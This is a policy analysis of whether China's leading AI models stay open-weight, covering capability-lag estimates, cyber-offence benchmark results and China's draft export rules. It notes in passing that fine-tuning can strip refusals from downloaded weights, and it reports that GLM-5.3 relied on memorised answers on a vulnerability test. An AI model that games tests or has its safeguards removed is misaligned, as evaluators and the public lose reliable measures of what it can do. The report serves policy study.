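# US and Allied Policy if China's Best AI Models Stay Open, or Close

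## What are open weights, and what would an open or closed Chinese frontier look like?

Training an AI language model produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which a computer can load to run the model. The developer of each new model decides whether to publish the weights or keep them and sell access. Users reach the leading American models through services that the developers, and increasingly the US government, can cut off, as the National Law Review points out in a guide for companies choosing between AI suppliers. The leading Chinese models have mostly come as free downloads, and they trail the best American ones by some months.

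That difference now matters to governments. A downloadable model is cheap, and no foreign government can switch it off, but criminals can also download it and strip out its safeguards. In October 2026 China proposed export rules, Announcement 48, that could let it stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. The United States and its allies therefore have to plan for China's best weights either remaining downloadable or being withheld.

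### Downloads and services

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, adds that anyone can also modify them. The term is narrower than "open source", since a developer can publish weights but keep its training data and code private.

Licences differ too. DeepSeek publishes its current model under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost any use. Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot. Such terms matter to a bank or a cloud provider but do little to restrain a user who intends to break the law.

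A closed model's weights stay private, and users can reach the model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. Businesses usually connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's program send text to the developer's computers, where the model runs and returns an answer. The developer bills by the token, a fragment of a word. Alibaba, for instance, charges $1.50 per million tokens sent to its Qwen4-Max model and $4.50 per million tokens returned. Developers can sell API access to open models too, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with models whose weights they also give away.

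### What the weights give their holder

Someone who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without the prompts, documents or answers ever leaving those machines. Revolut, the financial company, had 2,000 engineers work with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. This takes substantial hardware. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes and calls the hurdle brutal. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with about 2.8 trillion weights. Holders without such machines can rent them or use one of the independent companies that host open-weight models. These hosts have at times undercut DeepSeek's own prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*.

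The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. Some closed developers offer fine-tuning as a paid service, but they see the examples and set the limits, whereas someone who has the weights can fine-tune without involving anyone else. The Spanish company Multiverse Computing (2026) compresses Z.ai's GLM models, measures and reduces their political bias, adapts them to EU law and distributes the results under its own brand. According to the National Law Review, Alibaba's Qwen family alone underlies roughly 40% of the new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

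Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as help with breaking into a network. When they offer a model as a service, they add software that screens prompts and answers, and staff who can close accounts. Only the trained refusals remain once the weights leave the company, and Hedlin writes that users can often remove them easily.

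Finally, anyone who holds open weights keeps the model for good, whereas access to a closed model can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. The National Law Review observes that an unpublished letter had cut off access for most of the world. Fable became available again on 1 July, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

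Ordinary business decisions have a milder version of the same effect. In September, DeepSeek (2026) announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send all requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash. Customers who had built products around V4-Pro got a different model under the old name. But DeepSeek had published the V4 series at its preview (DeepSeek, 2026, Chinese version of the announcement), so anyone who had downloaded V4 weights could keep running them unchanged.

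### Why nobody can take a release back

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and copy them. Tencent released its Hy4 model on four sites on the same day, and each download is a complete working model. Tencent could delete the pages or write a stricter licence for the next version, but it could not recall or disable the copies people already have. Hedlin describes this as the absence of a "kill switch". The developer's own government could not disable the copies either.

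If testers discover a month after launch that a closed model is better at attacking software than anyone had thought, its operator can add a filter or withdraw the model. If the model's weights are open, existing copies keep the ability, and a corrected version reaches only the users who want it. A developer that withholds its weights can still publish them later, but it cannot recall them once they are published.

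A closed Chinese frontier (the most capable models at a given time) would begin with a large stock of open models already in circulation. If every Chinese company stopped publishing today, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Hy4, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would remain on an unknown number of disks. Businesses would probably gradually stop using these models as newer closed ones surpassed them. Attackers would have less reason to switch, because an old model remains useful to them as long as the software flaws it can find are unrepaired.

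### Who publishes what

Six Chinese companies matter most here, and by early December 2026 they no longer all behaved alike.

DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, publishes V4.1-Flash, the smallest model of a new family, and says that a larger V4.1-Pro will follow. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, publishes its flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It opened the model to paying users on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they appeared on Hugging Face.

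Tencent, the company behind WeChat, launched Hy4 on 4 November and said it would release the weights and a safety document within days (Tencent, 2026). It released the weights on 20 November, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). Xiaomi, best known for its phones, has a competing open-weight model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. It is the only large open-weight model that Tom's Hardware places ahead of DeepSeek's on cost per task.

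Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has moved towards closed models. Its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. But on 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max only as a service. Stan (2026) notes in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company had published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships.

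Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is harder to classify as open or closed. It published GLM-5.3 in August. In November it launched GLM-5.4 to subscribers first and said that it planned to release the weights "responsibly", according to 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Xataka reports that Z.ai has set no date for the release. Z.ai's official reason is safety, but Xataka suspects a commercial motive, because developers already know GLM and may now be willing to pay for it.

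### The open case and the closed case

In the open case, anyone can download a model about as capable as the best one any Chinese developer offers as a service, within weeks of that model's launch. In the closed case, every Chinese developer at the frontier keeps its best weights private indefinitely. This counts as closed whether Beijing orders it or the companies choose it, although a company's choice is easier to reverse than a government order.

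The open case holds as long as one leading developer keeps publishing its weights, while the closed case requires all of them to stop. Alibaba has withheld Qwen4-Max, but the model does not appear from the available scores to be far ahead of the Kimi model anyone can download. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reproduces Alibaba's launch charts, in which Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, a coding test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 75.5. On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Stan gives Qwen4-Max 48.5 and Kimi K3.1 67.2. These are developers' numbers, and nobody independent has checked them. By these definitions, China was still in the open case at the start of December 2026, although one large company had opted out and another was undecided.

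### Between the two

Most of what Chinese companies now do falls somewhere between full publication and full closure. Classification depends on its purpose, and the same release can count as open for one purpose and closed for another. Analysts concerned with misuse need to know whether a malicious user can obtain a dangerous ability with nobody watching. Those concerned with the market need to know whether foreign companies, researchers and governments can build on Chinese models and keep doing so.

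Alibaba has announced that it will keep its flagship private and release smaller models for download, but it has not given their sizes or a date. This policy counts as open in an analysis of the market, because many buyers want a model that they can adapt and run on modest hardware, and few of them could host one with 2.4 trillion weights. In an analysis of misuse, it counts as closed only for abilities that the flagship alone has, and smaller models may soon gain those too. DeepSeek says that its small model, V4.1-Flash, already outperforms V4-Pro, its previous-generation flagship.

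Delayed publication of weights has become common. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed hardening first. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, Z.ai's own score was 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version, according to KIberblick. Moonshot released weights 12 days after making its model available as a service, and Tencent did so after 16 days. A release delayed this long still counts as open for both questions. The delay gives defenders a head start and the developer time to strengthen refusals, though anyone with the weights can later remove them. A model delayed without an end date, such as GLM-5.4, has to count as closed until the weights appear.

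A developer can also reduce a model's dangerous abilities before publishing it. Moonshot says it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the published version solved 81%. Kimi K3, released in the summer, had solved 33.3%, so removing the material cancelled about a sixth of the new model's gain.

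Tencent says that it left attack techniques out of Hy4's training data and that two of its own security laboratories found no obvious offensive risk, according to IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放*. Trimming the training data is more promising than training a model to refuse, because an ability the model never learned is harder to restore than one it was only trained not to use. But anyone with the weights and the right data can try to train the ability back in, and neither company's result comes from an outside tester. A trimmed release is open for market purposes, and it should also count as open when assessing misuse until independent tests show that the ability is absent and remains so after fine-tuning.

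The last mixed case, a state licence, does not exist yet. Beijing would decide release by release whether a model could be published. Once it approved a public download, anyone in the world could misuse the model. The market would be only partly open, because buyers could keep the models they had but could not count on a successor.

Beijing might instead license transfers to named foreign partners. Z.ai already has a similar commercial arrangement, called the "Sovereign Program". Its founding partner, Multiverse Computing, gets early access to new GLM models so that it can build optimised versions before they are widely available. Such licensing would have the same effect as open weights in the chosen partners' market, but would limit misuse as closed weights do, provided that no partner leaked or published the file.

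### What governments can do

Some of the policy tools available to the US and its allies apply to American weights, some to the use of Chinese weights, and some to neither.

| Lever | What a government does | What it acts on | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight export controls | Requires a licence to send weights, or sometimes access to a model, abroad | Mainly American closed models | A January 2025 rule on the weights of advanced closed models, which Commerce does not enforce but has never removed (National Law Review) |
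| Release thresholds | Sets a level of capability or risk above which developers may not publish weights | Models by developers under its jurisdiction | A complete ban on open-weight models, the extreme version, which Hedlin opposes |
| Restrictions on use | Bars agencies, contractors or companies from running certain models | Chinese models on home territory | A February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using an American supplier, Anthropic; a court blocked parts of the action (National Law Review) |
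| Public support for open models | Pays for, buys or promotes domestic open-weight models | The supply of alternatives | A promise to pay developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety (Hedlin) |
| Defence | Makes society harder to harm with a capability that has already spread | Software, laboratories and other possible targets | Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them |
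| Diplomacy | Negotiates common limits or safety standards with Beijing | Releases in both countries | Sharing safety methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union (Hedlin) |

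## How far behind are the best downloadable Chinese models?

As long as Chinese developers publish their best weights, an ability that first appears in a closed American model will eventually appear in a model anyone can download. Evaluators who measured this lag in 2026 mostly found it to be four to eight months, though their results for a single model can differ by a factor of two.

### The measurements

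To estimate a lag, an evaluator tests an open model, looks for the earlier closed model that did about as well, and counts the months between the two releases.

The longest of the main estimates comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. CAISI used nine sets of tests in cyberattacks, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and committed to that selection before seeing the results. Two of the nine are not public.

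CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together and put them on a scale where each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

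Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, rates the model as similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in overall ability and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in cyber ability. CAISI gave no lag in months, but the release dates put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and about four months behind on cyber.

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own cyber comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. The models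 also attacked a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been the best of its own time, so AISI's range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

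Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed models from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. It covered open-weight models from every country, but the top ones in its data were Chinese. For each day, Epoch measured how long ago the best closed model was last at the level of that day's best open model. It used a lenient test, counting the open model as level unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

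The evidence from later in the year is thinner. In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks and found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They called the results preliminary and did not estimate how far behind it was. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3, from August, scores as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber tests as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. For general ability, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

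Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag is harder to estimate. It scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the preceding weeks, so comparing that 47 with the scores it had given older models would not reliably show how many months behind Kimi is.

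### Why the answers differ

Evaluators have variously estimated that GLM-5.2 is 3.4, four, six and nearly seven months behind the frontier. The lowest estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page that uses an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs by subject. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail by about seven months on the organization's unusual test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

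Whether developers could see the tests in advance matters at least as much. These are some of CAISI's results for V4-Pro and two closed models, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Test | Public? | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
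| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | No | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

On the public tests, V4-Pro is about level with Opus 4.6, and on the others it is 16 or 17 points behind. CAISI notes that on the tests DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. In its technical paper, DeepSeek conceded a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

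One likely cause is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, and warns that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low. Models can also memorise answers. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so memorisation shortens the measured lag only if open models depend on it more. Another possible explanation for the table is the ease of the public science and mathematics tests, on which all three models now do so well that there is little room for a difference to appear.

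Rankings in the news can mislead for similar reasons. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the government institutes published Kimi K3's much weaker results on cyberattacks. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, a public leaderboard where DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The 2.3-point difference doesn't show how far behind DeepSeek is in time, because American developers might have taken a week or half a year to gain those points.

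Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, could also produce uneven results. The Decoder suggests that it may explain why Kimi K3 did well overall but poorly on cyberattacks. This is plausible because a developer can copy only what the other model will produce, and American services block much of the work involved in writing attacks. But it remains a hypothesis, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation accounts for their progress.

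Finally, results depend on how much computing a model may use on a task. Evaluators cap this by limiting tokens, which hurts a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer. CAISI allowed a budget of one million weighted tokens on PortBench. *On Kimi K3*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that Moonshot ran its own tests of Kimi K3 at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol use on similar tests. Thezvi guesses that the model is six months behind.

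A cap on spending would favour the Chinese models. At advertised prices, AISI's longest network runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. Extra attempts help if the model fails by bad luck, but do little if it lacks a necessary skill. AISI could not tell from its results why models stalled.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap and Epoch's of four months conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch's stricter comparison gives six months and Epoch expects its reliance on public tests to understate the gap. Six to eight months is the better estimate for general ability. For cyber ability, the range is four to seven months, and the lower end comes from AISI's larger set of tasks.

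### What the lag means for policy

The lag is roughly how long a dangerous ability stays limited to a few companies and the customers they approve. No restriction on Western releases can therefore delay its spread for longer than that.

Suppose a closed American model first becomes able to build complete attacks on web browsers in April. An open Chinese model can do the same in August if the lag is four months, or in December if it is eight. Forbidding Western developers to publish weights with this ability can keep it out of general circulation until then at the latest.

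The rule will usually achieve less than that, because Western developers would rarely have published such a model in April anyway. If one would have published in July, the rule gains one month in the first case and five in the second. If none would have published before the Chinese developer did, it gains nothing.

Defenders can use the whole lag, regardless of what Western developers would have done. A software company that starts in April and needs six months to find and repair its worst flaws will finish in October. If the lag is four months, attackers will have the ability in August, two months before the company finishes. With an eight-month lag, the company will finish two months before attackers have it.

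Something close to this happened in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, reports that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, and judges that GLM-5.3 also has strong cyber abilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the defenders' head start lasted less than five months. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the danger of open weights, but Z.ai itself reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.

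The upper limit holds only while Chinese developers keep publishing. If they stop, the wait for an open equivalent depends on the next-best developer willing to release its weights. The limit also applies only to rules about Western releases, because measures that slow Chinese developers can lengthen the lag. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months because Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made distillation harder. This is a projection, and nobody has yet measured a lag that long.

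The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, because each month covers more progress when models improve faster. The four-month lag that Epoch found in early 2026 corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For criminals, the effective lag is shorter than the measured one. CAISI tested the newest closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers use these models with the safeguards on, so an open model that is months behind may still be the most useful one a criminal can get.

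### Why an average can mislead about one ability

A government that worries about a particular ability needs the lag for that ability, and an average can be wrong in either direction.

ExploitBench gives partial credit for each stage of an attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. K3 didn't reach it in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it in 20 on average. Estimating the lag from total scores would therefore have made K3 look closer to a usable weapon than it was.

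On the simulated company network, by contrast, the average understates the threat from K3, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to succeed. UK AISI / CAISI report that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, but K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the same attack might well fail against a real company.

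Models can also gain a single ability abruptly. Kimi K3 built no complete browser attacks in July, but by the end of August GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. On Barry's cyber average, though, GLM-5.3 is at about the level the best closed models had reached in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in ability it saw in closed models in April.

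For some narrow skills there may be no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November comparison by A Security, an Israeli company. The company built web applications with hidden flaws and gave seven models the same leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The best of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%. Each application had only 14 flaws, so the difference is one flaw, and the comparison included no Anthropic model. Even so, a planner who assumed a six-month lead on this task would have been wrong.

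Less is known about how far Chinese models lag in biological weapons capability, because neither AISI's cyber study nor the CAISI assessments measure it. CAISI did ask GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

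## What would China's draft export rules do to open releases?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published draft Announcement 48, which proposed requiring export licences for the largest and best Chinese models. The ministries also promised near-automatic approval for open releases. If they adopt the draft as written, Chinese companies could keep publishing their weights, but each major release would need the government's consent.

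### What applies now

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. In recent years Beijing has mostly used it for industries where China dominates world production, such as rare earths and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The commerce ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) lists 40 proposed additions, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Six of the AI items would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

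None of these prohibitions or licences is in force yet. The public could comment until 15 November, and a source told Reuters to expect adoption by the end of the year. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a 3 December client note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the announcement as a consultation draft whose final scope was undecided.

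Since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register each transaction in a commerce ministry database before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The rule also covers exports that were already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, authorises its use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases by notice. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that required registration while the additions were still in draft.

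Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is not a licence. To register, a company reports the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. An open release has no single recipient and no price, so it fits this form badly. But the form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases, according to ChinaTalk. The ministry told journalists that companies have to judge for themselves whether they must register. IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the ministry's answers in full.

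Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, registered within a week. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) relays a report from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of the state broadcaster, that both had registered and had completed open releases and licensing abroad. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). So a company can apparently register a model before launching it, and at least two companies decided that they should register the publication of weights.

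### The tests for a restricted model

The draft would restrict the "core technology" of a large model. This includes the weights, important versions saved during training, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. A model needs to meet only one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications.
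- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights.
- It ranks among the top ten in the world on certain measures at the time of export.

No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which also appeared in an earlier American export rule. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk.

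ChinaTalk lists several models above the size threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released after that list, also exceeds the threshold, with about 2.8 trillion parameters. In October, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai had no model above 2 trillion parameters, though each had one near or above 1 trillion. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

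A model with a design called mixture of experts can exceed the size threshold while staying far below the training threshold, because it uses only a small part of its weights for each token. The number of training operations is commonly approximated as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, as its name indicates, has 2.4 trillion weights and activates 95 billion of them. It would need about 175 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, compared with about 7 trillion if it used all its weights for every token. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often choose this design, so the size threshold is more relevant to them. But they could avoid it by building a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion weights.

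The top-ten test could apply to almost any prominent model. The draft mentions overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency, and leaves the list open. It refers to "mainstream" testing organisations in China and abroad without naming any. Kimi K3 would probably have qualified in July for its front-end coding results. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash led A Security's test of finding software flaws, but the draft doesn't make clear whether one security company's test counts. A model could also be restricted for ranking among the world's ten safest, which makes little sense if the test is meant to stop dangerous exports.

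Two other items in the draft depend on a model's training data. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as services, and restrict those trained on "important data". Both are legal categories for information that bears on national security. The restriction on important data would not apply if the developer could lawfully obtain the data from public sources, or if the data made up no more than 0.1% of the training material and the developer met several other conditions, including measures to keep the model from reproducing the data. The Straits Times describes the size and top-ten tests as applying to models trained on important data. But Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), another law firm's summary, lists the training data as a separate ground, as do Jincheng Tongda & Neal. On the two firms' reading, Kimi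 K3.1 Pro is over the threshold whatever its training data.

### How a restricted model could leave China

The licensing rules would apply only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Whether a model needs a licence could therefore depend on how foreigners access it.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Runs the model in China and sells access through an API, app or website | No licence |
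| Installs a "lightweight" version on a customer's device | No licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new model | Licence, with "automatic" approval or similar relief |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, with "automatic" approval or similar relief |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Licence; not among the cases listed for automatic approval |
| Exports technology that is already public | No licence |

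Suppose Moonshot finishes a new model with 3 trillion parameters. It can sell API access to customers in Europe without a licence, but it needs one to publish the weights. The ministry says it would approve the application more or less on filing, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Once published, the weights are permanently exempt from licensing. The exemption presumably does not cover anything Moonshot kept private, such as its training code, so the company would still need a licence to sell that abroad.

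Moonshot might find it easier to release the model openly than to sell it to one foreign bank. A customer that runs the weights on its own computers receives restricted technology, and the ministry has not listed such transfers among the exports that qualify for automatic approval. Z.ai's early-access arrangement with Multiverse Computing could face the same problem if one of the models met a test for restriction.

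Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two steps in the ordinary licensing procedure for technology exports in general. A company first applies for permission to negotiate with the foreign party, and local officials have 30 working days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies for the licence itself, which takes up to another 15 working days. Together the steps take about nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. Moonshot and Tencent published their latest weights only about two weeks after launch. If officials used the ordinary procedure for open releases, they could add two months to that lag even if they approved every licence, unless developers applied well before launch. The procedure is also designed for exports under a contract with a foreign party, which an open release lacks, so the ministry would have to write separate instructions for automatic approval.

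### What remains undefined

Those instructions do not exist yet. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the promised relief as an exemption already in force. The ministry has not said when it could refuse automatic approval, whether it could attach conditions, or how much notice it would give before withdrawing the arrangement.

The draft also refers to open source, but most Chinese developers publish only weights. State media called the DeepSeek and MiniMax releases open source, which suggests the term is meant loosely. It is less clear whether it would cover Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose licence puts conditions on large commercial hosts. The exemption for devices is also vague. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies not to rely on the label "on-device", because a compressed model on a phone transfers much less technology than a full set of weights.

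The draft's cyber rules matter most for misuse. They would restrict AI-assisted tools that meet certain benchmarks for finding software flaws. They would prohibit technology that generates malicious code and alters it to evade detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Only restricted technologies are eligible for automatic approval, so a company could not get a licence to publish anything in the prohibited category.

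General-purpose models now have both abilities to some degree. Jincheng Tongda & Neal think the classification may depend partly on whether a company designed a system specifically or mainly for sensitive uses. If it does, few general models would fall under the ban. If officials looked only at what a model can do, the ban could stop the open release of a model such as GLM-5.3, even though it has fewer than 2 trillion parameters.

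### Why Beijing might want these rules

The ministry gives safety as its first reason. Its spokesperson warned that criminals or other hostile groups could use the listed technologies against critical infrastructure and government systems. The ban on malicious-code technology supports this explanation, as does the exemption for APIs, since developers can police how people use a service. But the ministry also promises its fastest approval for open releases, and a government concerned mainly with misuse would examine those more closely than other exports. Safety also does not explain the restrictions on chip design and solar cells.

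ChinaTalk sees the controls on frontier models and chip design mainly as protection of intellectual property, which Xi Jinping treated as part of national security in a 2020 speech. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who want to prevent the outflow of core technologies. This aim fits the items on source code and training methods, as well as the registration of foreign takeovers. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. Under the new rules, Beijing could block such a sale through export licensing. Protecting intellectual property explains less well why the rules would control weights that the ministry would let companies give away.

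Others think the draft gives Beijing a power it wants to hold in reserve. A fellow of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues in The Indian Express that the draft works "more as a switch than a wall". On this view, exporters would notice little today, but the government would learn where the technology goes and gain a veto that it promises not to use. The fellow cites the breadth of the tests and the API exemption, which keeps foreign users dependent on a Chinese supplier. Thorbecke also concludes, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply but is not doing so now. China set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times.

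This reading has the best support, partly because it is narrower than the others. It describes what officials could do under the draft, whether their motive was safety, commerce or bargaining power. The API exemption is consistent with all three motives, so it can't be used to tell which one applies.

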